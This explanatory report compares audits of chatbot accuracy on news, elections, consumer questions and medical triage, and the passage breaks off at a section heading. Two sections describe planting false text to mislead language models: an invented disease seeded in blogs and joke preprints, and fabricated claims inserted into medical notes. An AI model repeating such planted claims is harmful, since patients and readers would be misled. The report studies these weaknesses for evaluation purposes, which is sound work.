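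Full Fact's staff wrote benchmark answers and annotated the chatbots' responses by hand. They used five criteria: whether the claims were accurate, whether the chatbot cited good sources and admitted uncertainty, whether the information was current, whether the answer stayed materially the same over time and across rewordings, and whether it treated democratic questions in a balanced way. Manual annotation avoids the risk that an AI judge shares the mistakes of the systems it marks. The drawback is a short list of questions, all chosen by one organisation.

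The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. That is a substantial result, because a chatbot that repeated the most prominent claims on the web about asylum seekers would have failed there. Full Fact found that the chatbots' recurring errors were presenting outdated information as current and missing changes to a policy or figure. It points out that such errors have real consequences when the facts concern people's rights or entitlements.

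Which?, a British consumer organisation, found errors of this type in a separate test of financial questions:

- Asked how to calculate capital gains tax, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) both quoted rates that had not applied since October 2024.
- Asked how to trace a lost pension, ChatGPT directed the tester to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. The government's Pension Tracing Service does this job.

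AI Overviews draws on Google's search results, so the tax error shows that web access does not guarantee a current figure. Pages with the old rates are still online, and many were correct when published.

Several chatbots in Full Fact's test also gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. This is an easy mistake to make with voter identification, which is required at polling stations for council elections in England but not in Scotland or Wales. Answering "yes" when asked whether voters need it is therefore right for most people in the UK but wrong for millions. Most British people live in England, so text about English rules is likely to dominate the training data. Which? similarly found that chatbots tended to give American information unless testers made clear that they were in the UK. When asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions,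 ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave replies of little use to a British customer.

This kind of error happens because the chatbot lacks the user's location, so newer data would not fix it. The chatbot has to ask where the user lives or state which places its answer covers.

Answers also changed from one day to the next. Full Fact describes a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Whatever the cause, a person who asks only once may get a bad answer. Daily testing catches such changes but cannot easily show whether they come from chance, different search results or an update to the product. Asking each question twenty times on the same day would help separate chance from a real change.

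The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested a wide range of questions rather than repeating the same ones. Its CitizenQuery-UK dataset has more than 22,000 questions and answers, generated by computer from the government's public website. The institute tested 11 models for accuracy, abstention and length, and found that they performed comparably, with small and open models able to do as well as large commercial ones. It also found high variance and "long tails", a minority of answers much worse than the rest, and concluded that these undermine trust. Full Fact found roughly the same pattern of good average performance with a few bad answers, using about a thousandth as many questions.

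### Bixonimania

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would pick it up. They gave it symptoms such as sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time.

She gave her own account in a Scientific American podcast interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She wanted to show students, most of them in medicine or psychology, how text travels from the web into a chatbot. She mentioned the word in a few blogs and online posts and then put out preprints (papers shared online before peer review), without running a mass campaign.

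The preprints were openly fake. Their lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name she says Google Translate renders as "the Lying Loser". The author's university and its city were both invented. The methods section stated that the entire paper was made up and that its 50 participants did not exist. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab, and the funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*.

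According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, chatbots were citing the condition as real within weeks. Smithsonian magazine names ChatGPT as one that might have pointed users to it. When Osmanovic Thunström described red or pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They moved on to blue light only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen, and then suggested hyperpigmentation (darkened skin) and eventually bixonimania.

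People made the mistake too. A peer-reviewed journal article cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots even more likely to treat it as real, since the word now appeared in a respectable source.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying the web since 2007 and whose archive is a major source of training data. But the earliest answers, which cited a new paper within weeks, probably came from live search. After a page enters the archive, a developer normally needs many months to filter the data, train a model, test it and release it. Models trained later could also have learned the word from their training data. In the interview, she mentions both training data and real-time information from the internet but doesn't separate their effects. Asking the same models with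 search switched off would have separated them.

The experiment also gives no failure rate, and using an invented word made the hoax easier. No accurate page about bixonimania existed, so a search for it could return only the team's own texts and whatever had copied them. A false claim about diabetes would have appeared alongside a vast amount of sound medical writing. The experiment shows that a small amount of text can mislead chatbots about a topic with no other sources, but not that a few blog posts can override established medicine in their answers. Now that magazines have described the hoax, a chatbot with search should find the explanation, whether or not it has become any better at judging sources.

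### Fabricated claims in a doctor's note

Osmanovic Thunström gave her fictitious author a university affiliation because she expected an institution to lend credibility. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested the effect of such signs of authority more systematically in a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They placed fabricated medical claims in hospital discharge notes, simulated patient cases and social media posts, and recorded how often language models treated the claims as true.

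Accounts of the study's size differ. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that it tested 20 models, some general and some trained for medicine, with 3.4 million prompts. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from Mount Sinai, which led the research, reports nine leading models and more than a million prompts.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the most reliable model accepted more than 10% of the fabricated claims and the worst more than half. Larger models were less susceptible, with some exceptions. Errors in realistic discharge notes misled the models more often than errors in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

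The researchers put the false claim directly into the prompt, so these figures don't measure what the models had learned in training or what they would find on the web. But retrieval also gives the model outside text, and a false page that looks official may have the same advantage as the doctor's note.

Some trust in a discharge note is also sensible, because most of what doctors write is correct and a system that disputed every line would be useless in a hospital. Since all the test material contained fabrications, a model could score perfectly by rejecting everything. The range of 10% to over half therefore shows how well the models resist planted errors, and a full assessment would also count how often each model wrongly rejects a true statement.

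### Before and after a correction

Starting in February 2026, reporters at Full Fact tested how chatbots respond when a correction appears online. Just before publishing an article about a false or misleading claim, they asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutrally worded question about the claim, then asked again after publication. In August the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

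Full Fact's published list has 33 entries from before the articles appeared and six from after. Many entries involve several models. Grok gave a wrong answer in 23 of the 33 earlier entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11, Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven. The list leaves out claims that the models handled correctly, so these counts are not error rates. The claims were also deliberately hard, since each had misled enough people to warrant a fact check.

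Twenty-seven of the 33 entries concern a picture or a video. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. ChatGPT mistook a clip from a video game for footage of Israel's missile defences. Chatbots also made the opposite error, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

The articles clearly helped in several cases. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer afterwards, as did every model that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for an election celebration. Grok and one Gemini model referred to the charity's articles when correcting their answers about other claims. No developer retrains a model within days of each fact check, so live search must have supplied the new information.

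Search can therefore fix an answer once someone has published a clear correction and the chatbot finds it. It helps much less in the hours before that, when the false posts may be the only pages on the subject. Even after a correction is published, search does not reliably fix the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission as real, and Grok did the same with a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Search can also add errors. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

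Grok also got one fact right and another wrong in the same exchange. It had invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quotation but denied that Mamdani was mayor. He took office in January 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's training data end, as *LLMLagBench* estimates it. Most likely, Grok corrected the quotation using search but relied on its older training data for whether Mamdani was mayor. Users cannot easily tell which parts of an answer a chatbot has looked up and which it has not.

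OpenAI and Google both disputed how far the results apply to their customers, because the charity had reached the models through an API, a channel for software developers, rather than the apps most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. That objection applies more to the two 2.5 models than to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to what Full Fact called Google's most recent generation. Google also said that its consumer website "consistently debunked" the same claims when its staff tried them. The staff did so after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the charity's articles were already online for Gemini to find, so their test is weak evidence of what a customer would have read on the day a false picture began to spread.

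OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that could not open the picture had little chance of identifying it, which may explain why an answer was wrong but not why it was so definite. ChatGPT matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to footage supposedly posted by an Israeli outlet on 26 October 2024, and it named a street in Tel Aviv. A useful reply would have been that it could not see the video.

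Chatbots did much better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, to write 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, which had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR published its results at the end of August, so others had had weeks or months to publish rebuttals of many of them. Full Fact asked its first round of questions before its own rebuttals existed. NPR and Full Fact also tested different claims and accessed the models in different ways, but the extra time for rebuttals alone could explain a good part of the gap.

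## Same-day news: audits of chatbots that search the web

A chatbot's model is trained before the day's news happens, so its answers about that news depend on what the product finds on the web. Audits of these answers have produced very different results. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reported significant problems in 45% of answers. In February 2026, a Stanford University team found that the best chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of questions about the day's news. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, reported a failure rate of 90% on questions about the 2026 United States midterm elections.

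The results differ mostly because the groups asked different questions and counted different things as failures. Suppose a chatbot gives the correct death toll for an earthquake but links to a page that never mentions it. The Stanford team would have marked the answer correct, while the broadcasters' journalists could have recorded a significant sourcing problem. If the link led to a Chinese state newspaper, the answer would have failed Forum AI's test even if the page supported the number.

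### Multiple-choice questions from the BBC

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on news from six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day from 9 to 22 February, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions per service from that day's articles. Each question asked for one detail, such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and had five answer options. The team put all 2,100 questions to each chatbot through its company's developer interface, with the company's own web search switched on, and collected 12,600 answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

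| Model | US & Canada | Afrique | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
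| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

These are high scores for details that were only hours old. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test that uses weekly news quizzes, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s in 2024. Search accounts for much of the Stanford result. On the US & Canada questions, chatbots that scored 89% to 97% with search scored 51% to 61% without it. Random guessing would have scored 20%.

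The chatbots' ranking is less certain than their overall performance. Gemini 3 Flash came first on questions it had written, and Suzgun and colleagues warn against reading much into its small lead over Grok 4. The BBC also restricts AI companies from copying its pages, so companies that respect the restriction have to find the facts elsewhere. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 two months before the test, so GPT-5's score of 85% may not reflect what ChatGPT users were getting at the time.

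People rarely have five answers to choose from outside a test, so on 6 April the team gave the chatbots one day's questions both with and without the options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three AI judges marked the answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11 points and GPT-4o mini about 22, but the models' ranking stayed the same. Some of the overall drop of 16 to 17 points may come from chatbots declining to guess, because the judges marked replies such as "I could not find..." as wrong.

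### Where the search went wrong

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the average score was 79.3%, nearly ten points below the next-lowest service. Scores in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of those in English, so the chatbots were not generally worse outside English. The models also write fluent Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues attribute most of the gap to search, which found fewer useful pages for Hindi questions. For GPT-5, search added 31 points on the US & Canada questions but only about 15 in Hindi. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site, including Hindi news outlets, although it made up only 3.1% of citations.

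Part of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots did worse on these subjects in every language. The team also sent all its questions from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English pages, so someone asking from Delhi might get better answers.

Three AI judges sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

- In 38.8% of them, the cause was retrieval failure: the search found nothing relevant enough to answer the question.
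- In 32.7%, the chatbot substituted a different source. It found a page on the right subject that gave another figure, date or quotation, and it answered from that page.
- In 9.2%, the chatbot had the right information but gave its answer in the wrong form, for example by choosing the wrong letter.
- In 8.2%, the model overrode what it had found with its own reasoning.

Misreading the correct source accounted for only 3.3%. These shares are approximate because the judges all agreed on just over half of the answers and all disagreed on 9.4%. "Retrieval" also covers some of the model's own work, because the model writes the search query and chooses among the results.

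One of the Hindi questions, about the percentage of the world's working merchant mariners who are Indian, illustrates source substitution. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but GPT-5's search led it to a shipping industry site in English. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study by two of its authors, reports that the site carried a widely quoted figure of 10% to 12%. GPT-5 replied in Hindi that the share was about 10%, and the team marked this wrong. GPT-5 had understood the question and read the page correctly, but its one-sentence reply linked to the site without indicating that other sources had a different figure.

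Whether that answer was wrong is debatable. The question as published does not mention the BBC, and Suzgun and colleagues accept that such answers can be defensible as general knowledge. Grok 4 also lost a mark for using Wikipedia figures to calculate that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged five million viewers, because the BBC had written "about six million". In these cases the score measures agreement with one article more than factual accuracy.

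Other substitutions would have seriously misled a reader. BBC Arabic reported that the authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from the flooded Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir. When asked for the number, GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, probably an earlier count. Because 50,000 was not one of the answer options, GPT-5 chose 10,000.

### Questions with a mistake in them

People often misremember the news they ask about. To test how chatbots handle such errors, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 US & Canada questions and added a sixth option, such as "None of the above". One question, about the conservative plan for government called Project 2025, asked what share of its policies the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but that figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform.

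The four chatbots in this test had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same service. They scored between 19% and 70% when the question contained a false premise. The team also recorded how often each chatbot pointed out or corrected the false premise.

| Model | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
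| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Noticing a mistake and choosing the right option are partly separate skills. Claude often identified the false premise in its reasoning but then failed to find the correct fact or picked a wrong option anyway, so someone who read its full reply would often have learned that the question was faulty. Grok often found the right facts without noticing that the question contradicted them, so a reader might have got the right answer and kept the mistaken belief. The multiple-choice format probably widens the difference between the two skills. A chatbot that replied "53%, but the figure comes from another organisation" would have helped a real user but lost the mark for choosing the 53% option.

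GPT-5 did poorly on both measures. One question was about the birth name of "Jesse Jackson Jr." and included the false claim that he had just died at 84. The man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 gave a birth name for the son and did not mention that he was alive.

The 19% is not GPT-5's accuracy on ordinary news questions, and nobody has measured how often users make such mistakes. The test also covered only four days and one language. Suzgun and colleagues describe the results as suggestive.

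### What 22 broadcasters found

The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers longer answers to more open questions. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions that audiences had actually asked to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They did so in 14 languages, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers on five criteria:

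- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited source supports the claims
- a clear separation of opinion from fact
- editorializing, meaning opinions or judgements that the chatbot added to a broadcaster's reporting
- enough context for a reader who does not know the subject

Journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An answer with at least one significant issue counted toward the 45%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. If minor issues count too, 81% of answers had a problem.

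An answer with a sourcing issue could still be true. The issue could be that the answer gave no source, or that the journalist was unable to check the source. Gemini also greatly raised the overall rate of significant issues, which would have been about 34% without it. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three had them in 30% to 37%.

Some of Gemini's sourcing was very poor. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news. It linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information in the answer. However, the broadcasters had begun their questions by asking the chatbots to use the broadcasters' own material where possible. Most users don't do this, and it added an instruction that the chatbots could fail to follow.

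The EBU (2025) reported accuracy problems that included hallucinated details and outdated information. The German broadcaster DW reported that one answer named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. Another named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. These errors resemble the outdated tax rates and pension services that Which? found in its tests.

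The rate of problems depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and 47% of answers about the still-changing death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The Stanford test could not include questions like the one about Orbán because they have no single correct answer.

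The chatbots had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. In the BBC's own part of the work, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Refusals also fell, from 3% of questions to 0.5%, but a drop that small explains little of the change in quality.

The broadcasters have a stake in the subject, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and use their report to call for more control over how AI companies use their work. The report's figures are also getting old. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so a further round had apparently not appeared by then.

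### Election questions in 2026

The 90% failure rate that Forum AI reports in *Introducing NewsBench* is for questions about the midterms, and it comes from a stricter rule. An answer failed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one political side or cited a media outlet controlled by a foreign state. The company collected 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects.

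Factual errors were much less common. They appeared in about 30% of all answers, and Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports them in nearly 36% of answers about elections. If the two election figures cover the same answers, more than half of the election answers had no factual error and failed only because of their political lean or sources.

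Some of those failure ratings are easy to defend. ChatGPT agreed with both a statement that voter identification laws protect democracy and a statement that they threaten it. Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. But the rule treats any citation of a state outlet as a failure, and an answer about China's position on a dispute might reasonably include one. The errors also varied in size, from a share price that was off by a few dollars to Gemini's statement that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%.

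AI judges graded the answers. The company had interviewed former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts about what makes a good answer, and it adjusted the judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. The judges still disagreed with the experts about one time in seven, and because an answer had to pass three checks, a mistake on any one of them could wrongly fail it.

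*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies disinformation, tested six models in June 2026 on how to vote in ten American states. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, on topics such as registration and postal voting, and five leading questions that contained disputed or misleading claims. They asked every question in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. After an AI model had flagged possible errors, seven analysts marked the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources.

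In English, 29% of the ordinary answers failed. Of the total, 16% were correct on the main point but left out something a person could lose their vote by not knowing, such as a deadline, and about 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the models from xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 61% and 66%.

Several errors came from recent changes in the law. In 2026 Arizona voters had five calendar days after the election to confirm a signature that officials could not match, but every model except Gemini gave the former deadline of five business days. Because election day was a Tuesday, a voter who followed that advice could have missed the deadline by two days. Meta's Muse Spark also twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November.

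Accuracy also depended on how directly the question addressed a rule. Utah asks postal voters for four digits of an identification number, but officials can check the signature if the digits are missing. When the researchers asked about this rule, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. They also asked related questions about postal voting, as a voter who didn't know about the rule might. Of those 36 answers, only nine mentioned the digits and four the signature check.

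In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%. Omissions caused nearly two-thirds of the drop. As in the Stanford study, the models did badly when they had no sources. Only a third of answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

The models did much better on the leading questions, refuting the misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones and endorsing it in only 1% and 2%. NewsGuard (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, but it tested different claims and models. The Stanford team's false premises were also harder to catch. ISD's questions were about a well-known claim of election fraud, and a search could find many rebuttals that journalists had already published. A wrong name in a question about yesterday's news is incidental to what the user wants to know,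 and nobody has written a fact check about it. Even in ISD's test, five of the six models failed to refute a less familiar claim about ballot collection in North Carolina.

ISD chose states with recent legal changes and past disputes, so the error rates it found are probably higher than the national average. It also asked each question only once, whereas Full Fact repeated its questions daily, and it reached five of the six models through developer interfaces. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT gained voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials, in October. That was before the vote but four months after ISD's test.

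### Comparing the audits

The table lists the overall failure rate and the rate of factual failures separately. The rate of factual failures is the closest thing the audits have to a common measure.

| Audit | Questions | What counted as failure | Models and date | All failures | Factual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | One detail from a BBC article of the same day, five options | Wrong option | Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 | 12% | 12%, or 29% to 30% without options |
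| EBU and BBC | 30 news questions from audiences, some open to judgement | A significant issue on any of five criteria | Free ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, May to June 2025 | 45% | 20% |
| Forum AI | Prompts on news and public affairs | Any factual error, partisan lean or foreign state source | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, results published May 2026 | 90% on the midterms | 36% on elections, about 30% overall |
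| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in ten states | Incomplete, outdated or wrong | Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, June 2026 | 29% in English, 45% in Spanish | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |

The overall rates range from 12% to 90%, but the factual rates range only from 12% to 36%. Much of the remaining difference could come from answer length. The Stanford team checked one fact per answer, while Forum AI failed an answer if it contained any error. A longer answer has more chances to contain an error, so similar systems could score 95% in Stanford's test and have an error in three out of ten answers in Forum AI's.

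The audits rank the chatbots differently, and length does not explain why. Grok came second of six at Stanford but had the highest error rate of the four chatbots at Forum AI, with a factual error in 43% of its answers. GPT-5 came fifth at Stanford, yet ChatGPT had the fewest errors at Forum AI, at 9%, and GPT-5.5 came first in ISD's test. OpenAI had replaced its model in the meantime, and Grok's access to BBC pages may have given it an advantage over its rivals at Stanford. All four audits predate the models that led Google's ranking in November 2026.

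## Medical advice: the Oxford trial and the ChatGPT Health test

The audits of news and election answers graded what chatbots wrote, but when someone asks about a symptom, the outcome also depends on what that person tells the chatbot and what they do after reading the reply. In a University of Oxford trial, language models on their own nearly always named a condition that fitted the case. People who used the same models did so only about a third of the time, less often than people who relied on their usual sources. A separate test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, led to reports that it missed 52% of emergencies, a figure based on four written cases.

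### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and asked them to act as though they had a medical problem at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios. One described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another described a new mother who felt constantly breathless and exhausted (University of Oxford, 2026). The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

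The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one built on GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the web. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. They chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. A list counted as correct if it included at least one condition the doctors had named.

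The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later searched the participants' chats for relevant conditions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in chats with participants | Chose the right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher than those of people using the models, which works out to naming one in a little under half of its responses.

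Across all four groups, people chose the right course of action 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

On their project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that chatbots "still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming a condition but not for deciding what to do about it. For a patient, getting to hospital in time usually matters more than knowing the name of the illness. The contrast between 95% for the models alone and 35% for people using them is for identifying conditions, and it exaggerates how much good advice people missed. The models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so at most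 44.2% of the time.

### Where the right answer got lost

The first problem was that people often left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in response to the model's questions.

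The models also made mistakes. Two of them gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. Others gave too much weight to a single word that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one chat, a model gave a UK user a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In the most serious example, two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words and got opposite advice from GPT-4o. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reprints the replies. GPT-4o suggested that one user had a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room. It told the other to go to an emergency room at once. The second user had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, which are classic warning signs, but a frightened patient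 cannot be expected to know which words matter.

Incomplete messages and model errors together reduced the share of cases with a relevant condition from 95% to about 69%, the average for the chats. A larger drop followed, as fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which only 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Some had little besides the chatbot's tone to guide them, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

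Doctors have trouble using these models too. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

To see whether ordinary tests would have predicted the result, the Oxford team tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set drawn from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the pass mark of about 60%. Their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using them, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, so they don't test either of the steps where participants had trouble.

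The team then ran 300 simulated conversations in which language models took the participants' place as patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their results also varied much less than people's. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Where simulated patients did ten percentage points better at choosing a course of action, real people did only two to three points better. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to real people's success.

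The trial also has limits. Its participants were paid volunteers acting out someone else's illness. Real patients may try harder and know more about their own symptoms, but they may also be in pain or frightened. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk.

### Models since 2024

Unlike many current models, the 2024 models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ did not work through intermediate steps before answering. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether the people using them will also do better. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with current models, so the 34.5% figure describes people using chatbots in 2024.

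The closest recent evidence concerns only the start of a conversation. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted cases that opened with vague messages (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). In one case, the patient first wrote only that they were throwing up and might have food poisoning. Later messages revealed that they had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, so the vomiting could have been a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

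In nine of the 12 combinations of model and case, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medication in the first reply. In a case of calf pain after a long journey, all three suggested treatment for a strained muscle before asking about the risk of a blood clot. But eight of the 12 first replies asked at least three questions relevant to urgency. When patients announced a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep, the models corrected it eight of nine times.

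When the team added a short instruction to ask questions before giving advice, early home-care advice disappeared from all 12 first replies. The models could therefore already begin an interview but often didn't by default. The study used four cases, with one run each and no real patients, so it cannot show how often this happens or whether it harms anyone.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Between 9 and 11 January, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested how well it judged the urgency of medical cases. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other also with measurements such as blood tests. This made 60 written cases, or vignettes.

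They then made 16 variants of each vignette by changing four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative had played down or exaggerated the problem, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance. They entered each variant once, in a new conversation, which produced 960 responses. Three doctors had set the correct level of urgency for each vignette using clinical guidelines:

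- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: book an appointment in the coming weeks
- C: get medical care within 24 to 48 hours
- D: leave for an emergency department now

For half of the vignettes, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, and 96% of ChatGPT Health's responses to these matched one of the two. The other half had a single correct answer. On these, accuracy was 93% at level B and 77% at level C, but only 35% at level A (non-urgent cases) and 48% at level D (emergencies). ChatGPT Health rated 65% of the non-urgent cases too high, mostly by recommending a routine appointment, and sent none of them to an emergency department. For 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

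### Four vignettes behind the 52%

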